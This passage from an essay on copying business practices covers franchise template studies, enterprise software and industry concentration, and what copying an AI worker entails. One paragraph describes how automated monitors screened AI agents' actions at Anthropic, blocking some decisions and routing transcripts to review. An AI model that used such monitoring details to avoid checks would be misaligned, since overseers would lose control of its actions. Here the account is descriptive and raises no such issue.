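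Most businesses are less delicate than a chip factory, and their managers often believe that a local branch should suit local customers. Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen tested this belief in their 2012 paper *Reproducing Knowledge*, which shares its main title with Rivkin's simulation study. They followed the outlets of a large American franchise that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services, mostly to small and home offices. An earlier version from 2007, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 111 closed during the period, after 3.4 years on average.

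Headquarters recommended 12 standard products and a share of sales for each, from 36% for the most important to 2% for the least. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix, and adjusted for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors. An outlet whose mix was one standard deviation further from the recommendation had about twice the risk of failure. The risk also doubled for outlets that earned one standard deviation more of their revenue from products outside the standard list.

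Only about 4.5% of the outlets closed, and most outlets that departed from the template survived. A deviation of this size might raise an outlet's chance of closing from, say, 4% to 8%.

The cause is also uncertain. An outlet next to a university may sell more photocopying than headquarters recommends because students want it, even if the owner has copied everything faithfully. The researchers reply that outlets with unusual sales also tended to sell products outside the list, which suggests that their owners chose to depart from it. But an owner whose shop was already in trouble might well start selling greeting cards in desperation. The trouble would then have caused the deviation, and adjusting for past growth would only partly correct for this. Owners who ignore advice about products might also ignore good advice about hiring and accounts.

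The study has no data on costs, so it cannot show whether the outlets that adapted and survived made more profit than those that kept to the franchise's template. It also cannot show that adaptation is a mistake in general, because that template had already worked at many sites. Shampoo makers, for instance, do better in India when they adapt by selling small packages, because many customers there prefer to buy a little at a time. *Redesigning routines for replication* (Gupta, Hoopes and Knott) discusses the view that a company has to redesign its routine before introducing it in a completely new setting, although the redesign studied in the paper failed.

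Adapting a practice during a transfer seems to make the transfer harder. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, expected companies that adapted a practice to have less trouble moving it across borders, but found that they had more. They too analysed 122 transfers, so this may be the same survey rather than independent evidence. Their result does not show whether the adapted practices did better once they were running.

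Strict copying also leaves a chain with fewer experiments to learn from. An outlet that tries something new may fail while other outlets learn from the attempt, a benefit that the survival of single outlets does not show. In *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies*, Friesl and Larty cite research on IKEA, where store managers could use formal channels to question existing practices and influence what the company copied. At Alpha, the managing director turned down several ideas from franchisees, who kept pursuing them anyway. This helped get the ideas considered, but franchisees who had spent their own money on them then expected compensation. Some franchisees also passed ideas directly to each other, so parts of the network began to work differently from the rest.

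D'Adderio (2014) describes a tension between copying a template exactly and changing it, because delaying changes also has drawbacks. Copying first and adapting later is a sensible compromise, but we can't tell from the franchise study how long to wait. A franchise could find out by randomly assigning new outlets to follow the template for either one year or three before they may change it, then comparing their profits as well as their closures.

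### Barriers from learning and barriers from ignorance

Two of the three main causes in Szulanski's survey, low absorptive capacity and an arduous relationship, are mostly problems of human learning. A new group has to learn the old group's skills from people who are busy, far away or hard to understand. An exact copy of an AI worker would already have those skills, but the problem would remain wherever the copy had to work with people or other AI systems that lacked its background.

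Exact copying gets around causal ambiguity where the unknown cause lies in the staff. But Szulanski points out that causal ambiguity can also come from features of the new setting that people do not fully understand. Intel's cooling hose, for example, was part of a building's equipment, so copying the staff would not have reproduced its length.

The weights don't measure how much of the total difficulty comes from each kind of barrier, because the causes are correlated and the survey has a single scale for causal ambiguity. Exact copies of the staff would, however, make the remaining ignorance easier to reduce. When a new branch staffed by people does badly, they may have learned the work poorly, the location may be wrong, or the branch may have been unlucky. With identical AI workers, the owner could largely rule out poor learning and look for the cause in the location, the customers or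 chance.

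## What happened when software made business processes cheap to copy?

The cost of copying business processes has already fallen sharply once. In 1992 the German company SAP released R/3, a program that linked the departments of a large company, and other vendors soon sold similar enterprise software. Once a company built a step of its work into such a program, every site running the program carried out that step the same way. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007), in *Scale without Mass*, argue that companies could now copy these parts of their work as exactly as they could copy a digital photograph, and that this changed how they competed. The title refers to companies that grow large without becoming slow to change.

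### A pharmacy chain and a discount store

In 2002 the American pharmacy chain CVS formed a team to find out why it was losing so many customers. About an hour before a customer was due to collect a prescription, the chain's computers checked that the drug was safe for them and then checked their insurance. The insurance check found problems with 17% of prescriptions, and staff could not solve most of these without the customer. The team moved the insurance check to when the customer handed in the prescription. Most of the problems had simple causes, such as a wrong date of birth or a change of employer, so the customer could fix them on the spot.

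CVS built the new order into its pharmacy software, and within a year more than 4,000 pharmacies were using it. Customers were more satisfied and more of them stayed. The software ran the checks in the new order automatically, so CVS did not have to teach thousands of teams why the order mattered.

The discount retailer Kmart tried to copy many of Wal-Mart's processes from outside the company. Kmart's shops often ran out of goods, while Wal-Mart's computers quickly sent sales and stock data from every shop to headquarters. In October 2000 Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme to rebuild its warehouses and computer systems. A year later it wrote off two distribution centres and some of the new IT, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy.

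Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the two cases to show that software makes it much easier for a company to copy its own processes than for a rival to imitate them. Kmart could buy the same kind of software as Wal-Mart, but at least 80% of the cost of such a project is spent on training and company-specific practices.

The cases differ in more than access to the original, though. CVS changed the order of two checks, while Kmart tried to change how the whole company supplied its shops. Kmart had also employed four chief information officers in five years. A change as large as Kmart's might have failed inside CVS too, and a rival could probably have copied CVS fairly easily by moving its own insurance check earlier.

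In another of their cases, a rival caught up quickly. In January 1998 the broker Charles Schwab began offering all its customers online trades for $29.95. Merrill Lynch matched the price in June 1999, added advice from its research staff, and was soon attracting new client assets faster than Schwab.

### Two firms in many cities

*Scale without Mass* includes a simple model of how better copying inside firms affects an industry. Two chains compete in many cities, with one branch each in every city. All the customers in a city go to the branch with the lower costs, because it can undercut the other. Each year both chains come up with new practices, and it is random whose best practice is cheaper and by how much. Branches copy their chain's best practice imperfectly, so the gap in costs varies from city to city.

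In an invented example, chain A's best practice costs $1 less per prescription than chain B's, and copying errors can shift the gap by up to $4 either way. In any given city, A is then somewhere between $5 cheaper and $3 more expensive. If all gaps in this range are equally likely, A wins five cities out of eight. As copying improves, A wins more cities. The last column gives the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares.

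| Largest shift from copying errors | Cities A wins | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| $4 either way | 62.5% | 0.53 |
| $2 either way | 75% | 0.63 |
| None | 100% | 1.00 |

Better copying also makes the lead change hands more often. In the model, copying errors slightly favour last year's leader. Suppose this advantage is worth 50 cents per prescription, so that B overtakes A only if B's best practice is more than 50 cents cheaper. If the gap between their best practices is equally likely to fall anywhere from $5 in A's favour to $5 in B's, B overtakes in 45% of years. With perfect copying the advantage disappears, and B overtakes in 50% of years.

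In the model, when copying is poor, both bakery chains have good and bad branches, so much of the variation lies inside each chain. Perfect copying makes all of a chain's branches alike, which leaves variation only between chains. Exact copying inside firms can therefore strengthen selection between firms even if nobody invents a better practice.

The result about changes of lead assumes that the chains start afresh each year and that last year's leader is no more likely than its rival to have the better new practice. This may be false. If the leader can build on what it already has, so that the gap ranges from $8 in its favour to $2 in its rival's, the rival overtakes in only 20% of years, even with perfect copying. The industry would be just as concentrated, but the same firm would usually lead.

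### The test on 61 industries

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the model on publicly traded American companies in 61 industries from 1987 to 2004. They measured turbulence by how many places the average company moved up or down its industry's sales ranking each year, and concentration by the yearly percentage growth of the Herfindahl index. They also measured each industry's IT intensity, the share of its physical and software capital made up of computers and software, in standard deviations.

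The researchers tested whether turbulence and concentration rose more after 1996 in industries that used more IT, because both might have risen everywhere in the late 1990s for reasons unrelated to software. The table shows the extra rise for each additional unit of IT intensity. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | All industries | Without outliers and industries with few firms | The same, weighted by employment |
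|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change of rank by sales (places) | 0.66 | 0.57* | 0.79* |
| Yearly change of rank by enterprise value (places) | 0.98* | 0.83* | 1.12* |
| Growth of Herfindahl index of sales (percentage points) | −0.03 | 0.83 | 2.07* |

The results for turbulence are fairly consistent, and even the 0.66 estimate is significant at the 10% level. The result for concentration is significant only in the weighted models, which give more influence to industries with many employees. The same is true when the researchers measure concentration by enterprise value, which is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company, including its debts.

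Even the weighted result does not show that industries that used a lot of IT came to concentrate faster than the rest. Before 1996, each unit of IT intensity went with 1.85 points less growth in the Herfindahl index per year. Adding the later rise of 2.07 points leaves a difference of about 0.2 points, which is much smaller than the margins of error. These industries had been concentrating more slowly than the rest, and their rate then caught up.

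The researchers say they cannot establish that IT caused the changes. Companies in a turbulent industry might, for example, buy more software because they fear falling behind.

### Other explanations for the 1990s

Two economists discussed the paper at the time, and both offered other explanations. Greenstein, in *Comments on Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Sorell, Zhu*, pointed out that the study doesn't measure the copying of business processes. It rests on the assumption that industries with a lot of IT do a lot of copying. Companies were also investing heavily in IT after 1996 because of the commercial internet, and these projects succeeded at some companies and failed at others, which could have changed the rankings by itself. He added that the stock market bubble of the late 1990s makes changes in enterprise value hard to interpret.

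He also asked why copying should have become cheaper only inside firms, when software vendors, consultants and engineers who change jobs all spread practices between firms. In his research with colleagues, a large single-site business in a city was at least as likely to use advanced internet technology as a site belonging to a bigger company. If cheap internal copying were the main advantage, the single site should lag behind.

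Zhu Wang, discussing *Scale without Mass*, suggested that industries with a lot of IT may simply be young. Market shares swing widely while a product is new and settle once it is standardized. He cited an index of market-share volatility, which for the American car industry fell from 22.6 in 1918–1928 to 5.6 in 1970–2000. For personal computers, it rose from 1.4 in the 1970s to 17.9 in the 1990s. Carmakers of the 1920s had no enterprise software, so market shares can be highly volatile without it.

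### Did firms with more IT open more sites?

A later study, *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023), looks at individual firms and comes closer to measuring replication. It uses confidential census data on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. When a firm doubled its IT spending per worker, it had about 2% more sites and operated in about 2% more postcode areas. Its sales were about 7% higher, after adjusting for its number of employees.

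The estimated effect on sales depends heavily on the method. When the researchers compared changes over five years, doubling IT spending went with only about 2% more sales. They also tried to isolate the effect of IT by predicting firms' IT spending from the share of desk workers in their industry in 2000, and estimated that doubling it raised sales by about 56%. But industries with many desk workers, such as finance, may have grown for other reasons. Neither the desk-worker method nor comparisons over three years or more showed a clear effect on employment, which fits the idea that firms with more IT sell more without many more staff.

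Sales rose more with IT spending at larger firms than at smaller ones. Across 815 industries, sales concentration rose faster where IT spending grew faster, but differences in IT growth accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in how much concentration changed. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that the largest American corporations have been increasing their share of sales and assets for a century. Enterprise software can't have started that trend, though it may have helped continue it in retail and services.

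The study also counts sites without showing whether new ones worked like the old ones or performed as well. A firm might use IT to run a hundred very different shops from one headquarters. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues have since added to the paper a model in which IT lets a firm copy the routines of its most efficient site elsewhere. The model explains how copying could produce these results, but the evidence for copying is still indirect.

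### Turnover after 2000

Turnover among leading firms has fallen since 2000 even as companies went on buying software, which is evidence against the idea that cheap copying inside firms makes leaders easier to overtake. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured how often one of an industry's top four firms by sales drops out of the top four. This became more common for several decades after 1970, but it has become much less common since 2000. According to Kevin Michel's summary of the study, turnover among the 100 largest firms also fell, to levels last seen in the 1970s.

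Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the decline to proprietary software, which leading firms build for their own use. Around 2000, the leaders began investing much more in it than the firms just below them. The gaps between leaders and followers in research spending, mergers and lobbying did not change at the same time, so these are less likely causes. Bessen and colleagues think the relationship is causal, although leaders who feel secure might also be more willing to pay for large software projects.

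The 2007 account has held up better on concentration than on turnover. In retail, the average share of the top four firms in an industry rose from 30% in the 1990s to over 40% in the 2010s, according to ProMarket. But leaders became harder to displace. *Scale without Mass* said that turbulence might fade if IT investment declined, but Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang show that IT investment grew rapidly after 2000.

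The two studies measure different things, since companies in the middle of an industry can change places while the top four stay the same. Still, the evidence fits the model better if leaders build on their last success than if everyone starts afresh. It also fits Zhu Wang's explanation, because young industries of the 1990s would have settled down by the 2010s.

The rate of new business formation was also falling. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) describes this decline as part of a slowdown that began in the early 1980s. In the 1990s, cheap copying helped existing firms overtake one another but did not reverse the decline in business formation.

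### Copying inside firms and between them

With AI workers, companies could also copy work that conventional software cannot handle. CVS could copy the order of the checks, but not its best pharmacist's way of calming a customer whose insurer had refused to pay. A chain staffed by AI workers could copy that too, so it could spread much more of what a good branch does well to all its other branches. If rivals could not do the same, the best chain would gain market share, and it might come to dominate its industry if it kept a lasting lead in finding new practices.

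AI workers might also make imitation easier for rivals, because they could take over much of the adaptation and retraining that make up most of the cost of an enterprise software project. *Scale without Mass* warned that if practices moved more easily between firms, differences in firms' returns might shrink. In the two-chain model, if B copies A's best practice immediately, the $1 gap disappears and selection favors neither chain.

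The effect on selection depends on how fast a practice spreads within a firm compared with how fast it reaches rivals. Suppose a practice takes one year to reach all of a chain's branches and five years to reach its rivals. All the branches then have an advantage for four years. If AI staff made both kinds of copying ten times as fast, that advantage would last less than five months. Unless customers also switched faster, the chain would win fewer of them before its rivals caught up.

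Some early evidence suggests that AI's effect on concentration has weakened as more firms use it. In an incomplete draft, *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the top firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in an industry where AI use grew one standard deviation more than elsewhere. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was close to zero.

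In their model, large firms gain first because they can best afford the fixed cost of adopting AI, and smaller firms win back some of the market once they adopt it too. Concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI, and they put the current American figure at about 18%. But a small firm that only subscribes to an AI service may never advertise for AI skills, so the link could be weaker after 2019 partly because job advertisements have become a worse measure of who uses AI. These firms' workers were also mostly human, so the data cannot show what happens when a firm can copy its whole staff.

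## What is copied when an AI worker is copied?

Suppose a ferry company has an AI worker that takes bookings, answers passengers' emails and rearranges trips in bad weather. The company wins a route to a second island and wants another worker just as good. The worker consists almost entirely of data, but the company doesn't control all of it, and some of it would be useless on the second island.

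| Part | What it is here | Who can copy it exactly | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Billions of numbers, set by training, that determine the model's responses | Whoever holds the files, often only the provider | Nothing |
| Instructions | A text about refunds, tone and when to call a person | The company | Timetable, prices, harbour names |
| Stored memory | Notes kept between tasks, such as a hotel's standing order for 12 seats | The company, if it stores the notes itself | Notes about local people and places |
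| Tools | Booking program, email, weather service | The owner of each program | Accounts with outside services |
| Access rights | Passwords, spending limits, permission to use the harbour's system | Nobody, in any useful sense | Nearly all of them |
| Working context | The text of the task in hand | The company, if it saves the text | Nothing, but it soon goes out of date |

A company that rents a model over the internet never receives the weights. It gets a second worker when the provider runs the same model on a second job, which works as well as copying the files as long as the provider keeps offering that model. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to get more control. Some providers let a company train their model further on its own data, and some developers publish "open weight" models that anyone can download and modify. Open models usually perform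 slightly behind the best closed ones. The lag was four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Access rights are data too, but copying a password only gives a second worker access to the same account. If the first worker may spend £5,000 a month on refunds, two workers with the same password share that £5,000. The bank or the harbour has to grant anything more. Copying working context has a similar limit. The company can save a half-finished exchange with a stranded passenger and start ten copies from exactly that point, but the passenger still needs only one reply.

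### Know-how that nobody has put into words

An experienced booking clerk may be able to tell from the wording of an email which passengers will accept a later boat. To pass this on to a new clerk, she has to explain it or let him watch her for a few months. If a model has learned the same thing from examples, copying its weights copies the know-how. This works even though nobody can say which of the numbers contain the know-how or write it down in a manual, since the workings of neural networks are, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "largely mysterious".

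With earlier software, people could copy only the knowledge that someone had put into words. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans. They consisted of hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules drawn from interviews with human experts, and they had limited commercial success. Anyone with the program could copy the rules perfectly, but the experts first had to explain what they knew. CVS's pharmacy software had the same limitation, since somebody had to specify the order of the checks.

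An exact copy of a model's weights contains only the know-how the model has learned, which may not fully match the skill of the person it learned from. The model can learn from the clerk's emails, but not from what she says to passengers on the quay unless somebody records it.

### Can a model pick up what the best workers know?

The best evidence on this comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most were in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, mostly because diagnosing the problem took time.

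The company gave some of these workers an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past chats, labelled by outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

Workers got the assistant at different times, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, partly because only two people could run the three-hour training session. This let the researchers compare each worker's change in performance with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant. They adjusted for the month and for how long each person had been in the job.

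| Group | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All workers | +15% |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |

After two months, new workers who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. With the assistant, the most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly lower customer satisfaction, perhaps because they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

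We would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on the practices of the best workers, who had little to learn from it. The chats give some support for this. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between high-skill and low-skill workers' text rose from 0.55 to 0.61. For comparison, skilled workers' own text from before and after they got the assistant scored only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since customers may also have started asking about different things.

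The workers also learned some of the know-how themselves. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had usually ignored its suggestions showed no such gain. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are noisy.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the results if they favoured their best people. But a small pilot, in which the company picked users at random from about 50 workers, gave similar results. The researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the assistant.

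The study is much weaker evidence about copying an organization. Each person worked alone, and the quality of one person's work didn't directly affect anybody else's, so the study didn't test routines that depend on several people, such as the nurses' handover between shifts. The company also kept its products, customers, managers and help pages throughout. The assistant never answered a customer itself, so the study doesn't show how good it would have been without a person to correct it. Even when it was working normally, it offered no suggestions in 30–40% of chats.

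The best workers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, so over time they may write fewer good answers of their own for later versions to learn from. The researchers found no decline in the assistant during the study, but the study was too short to rule out a later one.

### What lies outside the worker

Even with a perfect copy of the AI worker that takes its bookings, a ferry company expanding to a second island needs another boat and somewhere to moor it. These cost the same whoever takes the bookings.

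Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI workers themselves may need something like an occupational licence in fields such as law and finance. If regulators only had to approve a version of a worker once, its owner could make a thousand copies the next day. But if they had to examine every copy, the owner could add workers only as fast as regulators could examine them.

Contracts with fuel suppliers and hotels require a party that a court recognizes. Firms have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. For now, a copied worker has to act in the name of a person or company. A branch can use its parent's name, but an offshoot under separate ownership has to register and negotiate its own contracts.

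Reputation is partly copyable. Passengers who like the company on the first island may trust its name on the second, but they have no reason to trust an unknown company that uses copies of the same worker. Bad reputations are harder to handle. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an AI agent that once broke a contract should be permanently blacklisted. If it has a thousand copies, they may all have the fault that caused the breach, so customers could reasonably avoid every one.

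Copying the worker doesn't copy relationships with customers either. The worker's memory can include everything a hotel owner has ever written to it, but she is still free to book with somebody else.

A firm can copy its proprietary data as exactly as it copies an AI worker's weights. A ferry company, for example, can give every new branch its records of which sailings sell out at almost no cost, while rivals get them only if the company sells them or someone steals them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects such intellectual property to become more valuable once labour is trivial to copy. This seems likely where rivals can rent the same model, since AI staff alone would then give no firm much advantage.

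### Why identical copies behave differently

Two AI workers with the same weights, instructions and memory won't always do the same thing. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one partly at random. Suppose a worker faces ten decisions a day, each with two options, and takes its usual option 90% of the time. Two copies facing the same decisions would make all ten the same way on only about 14% of days.

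Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token. The copies should then match exactly, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which engineers asked the open model Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the place where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

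Rounding can make the same model answer the same request differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch's size may change the order in which it adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

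The engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a test on a smaller model, the same set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar option for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A company can therefore mostly get identical behaviour if it runs the model itself and accepts slower responses, though changing the hardware or the software version may still alter the answers.

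The first difference in the experiment was harmless because Queens is in New York City. But deciding whether to refund a passenger may be just as finely balanced, and a difference there costs money.

Neither kind of randomness builds up from one generation of copies to the next. If a worker has a bad week because it happened to word an offer badly, a new copy made from the original files is unaffected. In the Price equation, the randomness adds chance variation to w, the number of successors, but does not affect the transmission term.

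A copy can inherit differences that come from a worker's history. The worker on the windier island may accumulate notes about warning passengers early. If the company later copies that worker with its memory, the copy starts with those notes, including any that are wrong. Small early differences can also grow. Identical agents running the same simulated business have ended up with very different results.

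Changing the model changes what the company copies. When a provider updates or retires a model, the company keeps its instructions and notes, but it wrote them for the old model. An instruction to "be reasonable about refunds" might make one model generous and the next one strict. Suppose the provider changes the model once a year, and each change has a 5% chance of breaking a particular practice. Over a five-year selection cycle, the practice has a 23% chance of breaking at least once, which is more than the one-in-six loss that an advantage of 1.2 can offset. The company could reduce this loss by testing each new model before switching, or avoid it by continuing to use an open model whose weights it holds.

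Unlike ordinary copying errors, updates reach all of a company's branches at about the same time, so they may change what every branch does without creating much variation among them. Updates can also be harmless. In the customer-support study, people who got the assistant later received a more recent version and gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had in theirs. But these updates were to a single tool over a short period, so they were probably milder than a change to a new model.

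### Cheap to copy, costly to run

Replacing people is expensive even when a company isn't growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, and that each departure costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000. At those rates, a centre with 100 workers would spend $600,000 to $1.2 million a year to stay the same size. An extra copy of an AI worker costs almost nothing to make. Patel adds that a company can spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it can afford to make each one more expert. Special training that costs $1 million, for example, comes to $1,000 per copy if the company runs a thousand copies.

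Running the copies costs money for as long as they work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which nine agents built on its Claude models worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* gives the total as 800 hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, a worker that ran 40 hours a week would cost about $47,000 a year, and one that ran continuously would cost about $197,000.

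The agents in the trial closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, so the price may have been good value. Taking ferry bookings should need much less computing than research. But whatever the rate, the company gains from another copy only if the copy brings in more than it costs to run. If its work is worth $20 an hour and the computing costs $22.50, the company loses $2.50 an hour on each copy, even if copying is free.

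The price of computing may also rise if many companies copy their best workers at once. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that used to wait for people to be trained might then have to wait for computing power, or outbid other companies for it.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. At $22.50 an hour each, they would cost about $16 million a day, but that rate comes from a single research project and may be far from typical.

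Supervision adds to the running cost. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agents could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Anthropic said none of the research work it measured was fully autonomous.

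Few other companies own the model their agents run on, as Anthropic does. Its agents also work in software development, where agents are most common. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by Anthropic, which found that software developers were the first to use agents at scale and that other industries were only starting to test them.

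## How much should a copy differ from the original?

If the ferry company copies its booking worker exactly for every new island, each branch starts with the first worker's strengths and mistakes. If the copies differ a little, most of the differences will probably do harm, because the company chose the original for working well. But one might be an improvement that the company can copy to the other islands. In the franchise study, outlets that departed from the template closed more often, but a chain can't learn anything new from outlets that never depart from it.

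### Learning too quickly

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization in which people learn from the official view while the official view changes to match the best-informed people. The world consists of 30 yes-or-no questions with fixed right answers. Fifty people start with random beliefs, so that on each question a person is equally likely to believe yes, believe no or have no opinion. The organization also has a "code", meaning the beliefs in its rules and training, which starts with no opinion on anything. Two things then happen in each period:

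1. Wherever the code has an opinion and a person disagrees, the person adopts the code's view with a fixed probability, called the socialization rate.
2. The code moves towards the people who have more right answers than it does. On each question it may switch to the majority view among them, and a larger majority makes a switch more likely.

For example, if the code's learning rate is 0.5 and three more of these people disagree with the code than agree with it, the code switches with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The process ends when everybody agrees with the code. Nobody checks a belief against the world, so wrong answers spread as well as right ones.

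The faster people learned from the code, the sooner they all agreed, but the fewer right answers they ended up with. Organizations did best when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly from it. Suppose the code has the wrong answer to a question and 20 people have the right one. At a socialization rate of 0.9, only about two still have the right answer after one period. At a rate of 0.1, about 12 still have it after five periods, so the code has much longer to learn it from them.

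Starting with 50 copies of one person would be worse still, because the code could learn only what that person already believed, and that person would be right on about ten of the 30 questions. With varied people, the code ended up right on more than two-thirds of them.

March also tried mixing fast learners with slow ones. At the same average learning rate, a mixed organization ended up knowing more than a uniform one. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a reason to volunteer to be slow. An owner of AI workers wouldn't need volunteers, since she could leave some of them on their old instructions.

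Newcomers can supply variety too. When people learned quickly from the code, moderate staff turnover improved it, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered more when the world changed. When each right answer had a 2% chance of flipping per period, an organization with no turnover improved at first and then declined until its code was no better than guessing. Replacing 10% of the staff each period prevented this decline. The benefit shrinks if recruits' beliefs already match the code, and an AI-staffed organization that replaces each worker with an exact copy would get none of it.

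The model assumes that the organization can tell who has more right answers, which is often hard in business. It also assumes that people never learn from their own experience. If they could test their beliefs directly, agreeing too early would do less damage because they could still discover their mistakes. Finally, it assumes that the right answer to one question never depends on the answers to the others.

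### Choices that depend on each other

In a real company, the best answer to one question often depends on the answers to others. Suppose the ferry company has to choose its boats and its timetable, and its monthly profits would be as follows.

| | Three sailings a day | Hourly sailings |
|---|---|---|
| One large boat | £60,000 | £30,000 |
| Several small boats | £40,000 | £80,000 |

A company that runs one large boat three times a day loses money if it switches only to hourly sailings, because the boat sails half-empty, or only to small boats, because they can't carry the crowd that turns up for each sailing. If it tries one change at a time, it will never reach the best combination, which is small boats sailing every hour.

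Researchers picture this as a landscape in which each combination of choices is a place and its profit is the height. If the choices don't affect each other, the landscape has a single peak, and any company can reach it by keeping every change that helps. If they do, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks, and a company can get stuck on a low one. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) adapts the standard model of these landscapes from evolutionary biology. In the model, N is the number of choices and K is the number of other choices that affect the payoff from each one. If N is 12 and each choice is yes-or-no, there are 4,096 combinations.

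A rival that copies the hourly timetable but keeps its large boat halves its profit. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, studied this problem with a model that varies the number of choices and the interactions among them. He held the imitators' accuracy constant, at a level below perfect, and found that their mistakes hurt them more as complexity increased.

In his later simulation, *Reproducing Knowledge*, the strategy's better-informed owner had a clear lead over such an imitator only at moderate complexity. A simpler, invented example shows why. A strategy has 60 yes-or-no choices in groups of equal size, and a group earns money only if every choice in it is right. When copying, the owner gets each choice wrong 10% of the time and the rival 30%. Both then try changing one choice at a time and keep any change that raises profit. They can repair a group with one mistake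 but not a group with two, because correcting either mistake alone earns nothing.

| Choices in each group | Value the owner's copy keeps, on average | Value the rival's copy keeps, on average | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 92% | 53% | 39 |
| 10 | 74% | 15% | 59 |
| 20 | 39% | 1% | 38 |
| 60 | 1% | 0% | 1 |

When a strategy is simple, both its owner and a rival can correct all the mistakes they make in copying it. When it is very intricate, both fail, even though the owner's knowledge is only slightly imperfect and the rival's is highly imperfect, as Bengtsson and Lindkvist explain in their account of Rivkin's result. At moderate complexity, the owner has an advantage because its copy usually starts close enough to the original for it to correct the mistakes.

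The gap between the owner and the rival peaks at a different group size if the owner's information improves. If exact copies of AI staff cut the owner's errors to 1% while the rival's stayed at 30%, the gap would be widest with 20 choices in each group, where the owner's copy would keep 98% of the value on average and the rival's 1%. Even with all 60 choices in one group, the owner's copy would keep 88%, so the owner could reproduce intricate strategies that were almost impossible to copy before. The owner's lead depends on the rival having no access to the same copies. It also depends on the staff accounting for most of the 60 choices, because a ferry company with exact copies of its staff could still get the harbour or boats wrong.

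### Copying only part of the leader

Mistakes in copying can do harm, but they may also help. In *The power of imperfect imitation*, Posen, Lee and Yi (2013) simulated followers with a limited ability to copy the market leader. Followers who copied imperfectly could do better than perfect imitators, and occasionally overtook firms that had been ahead of them.

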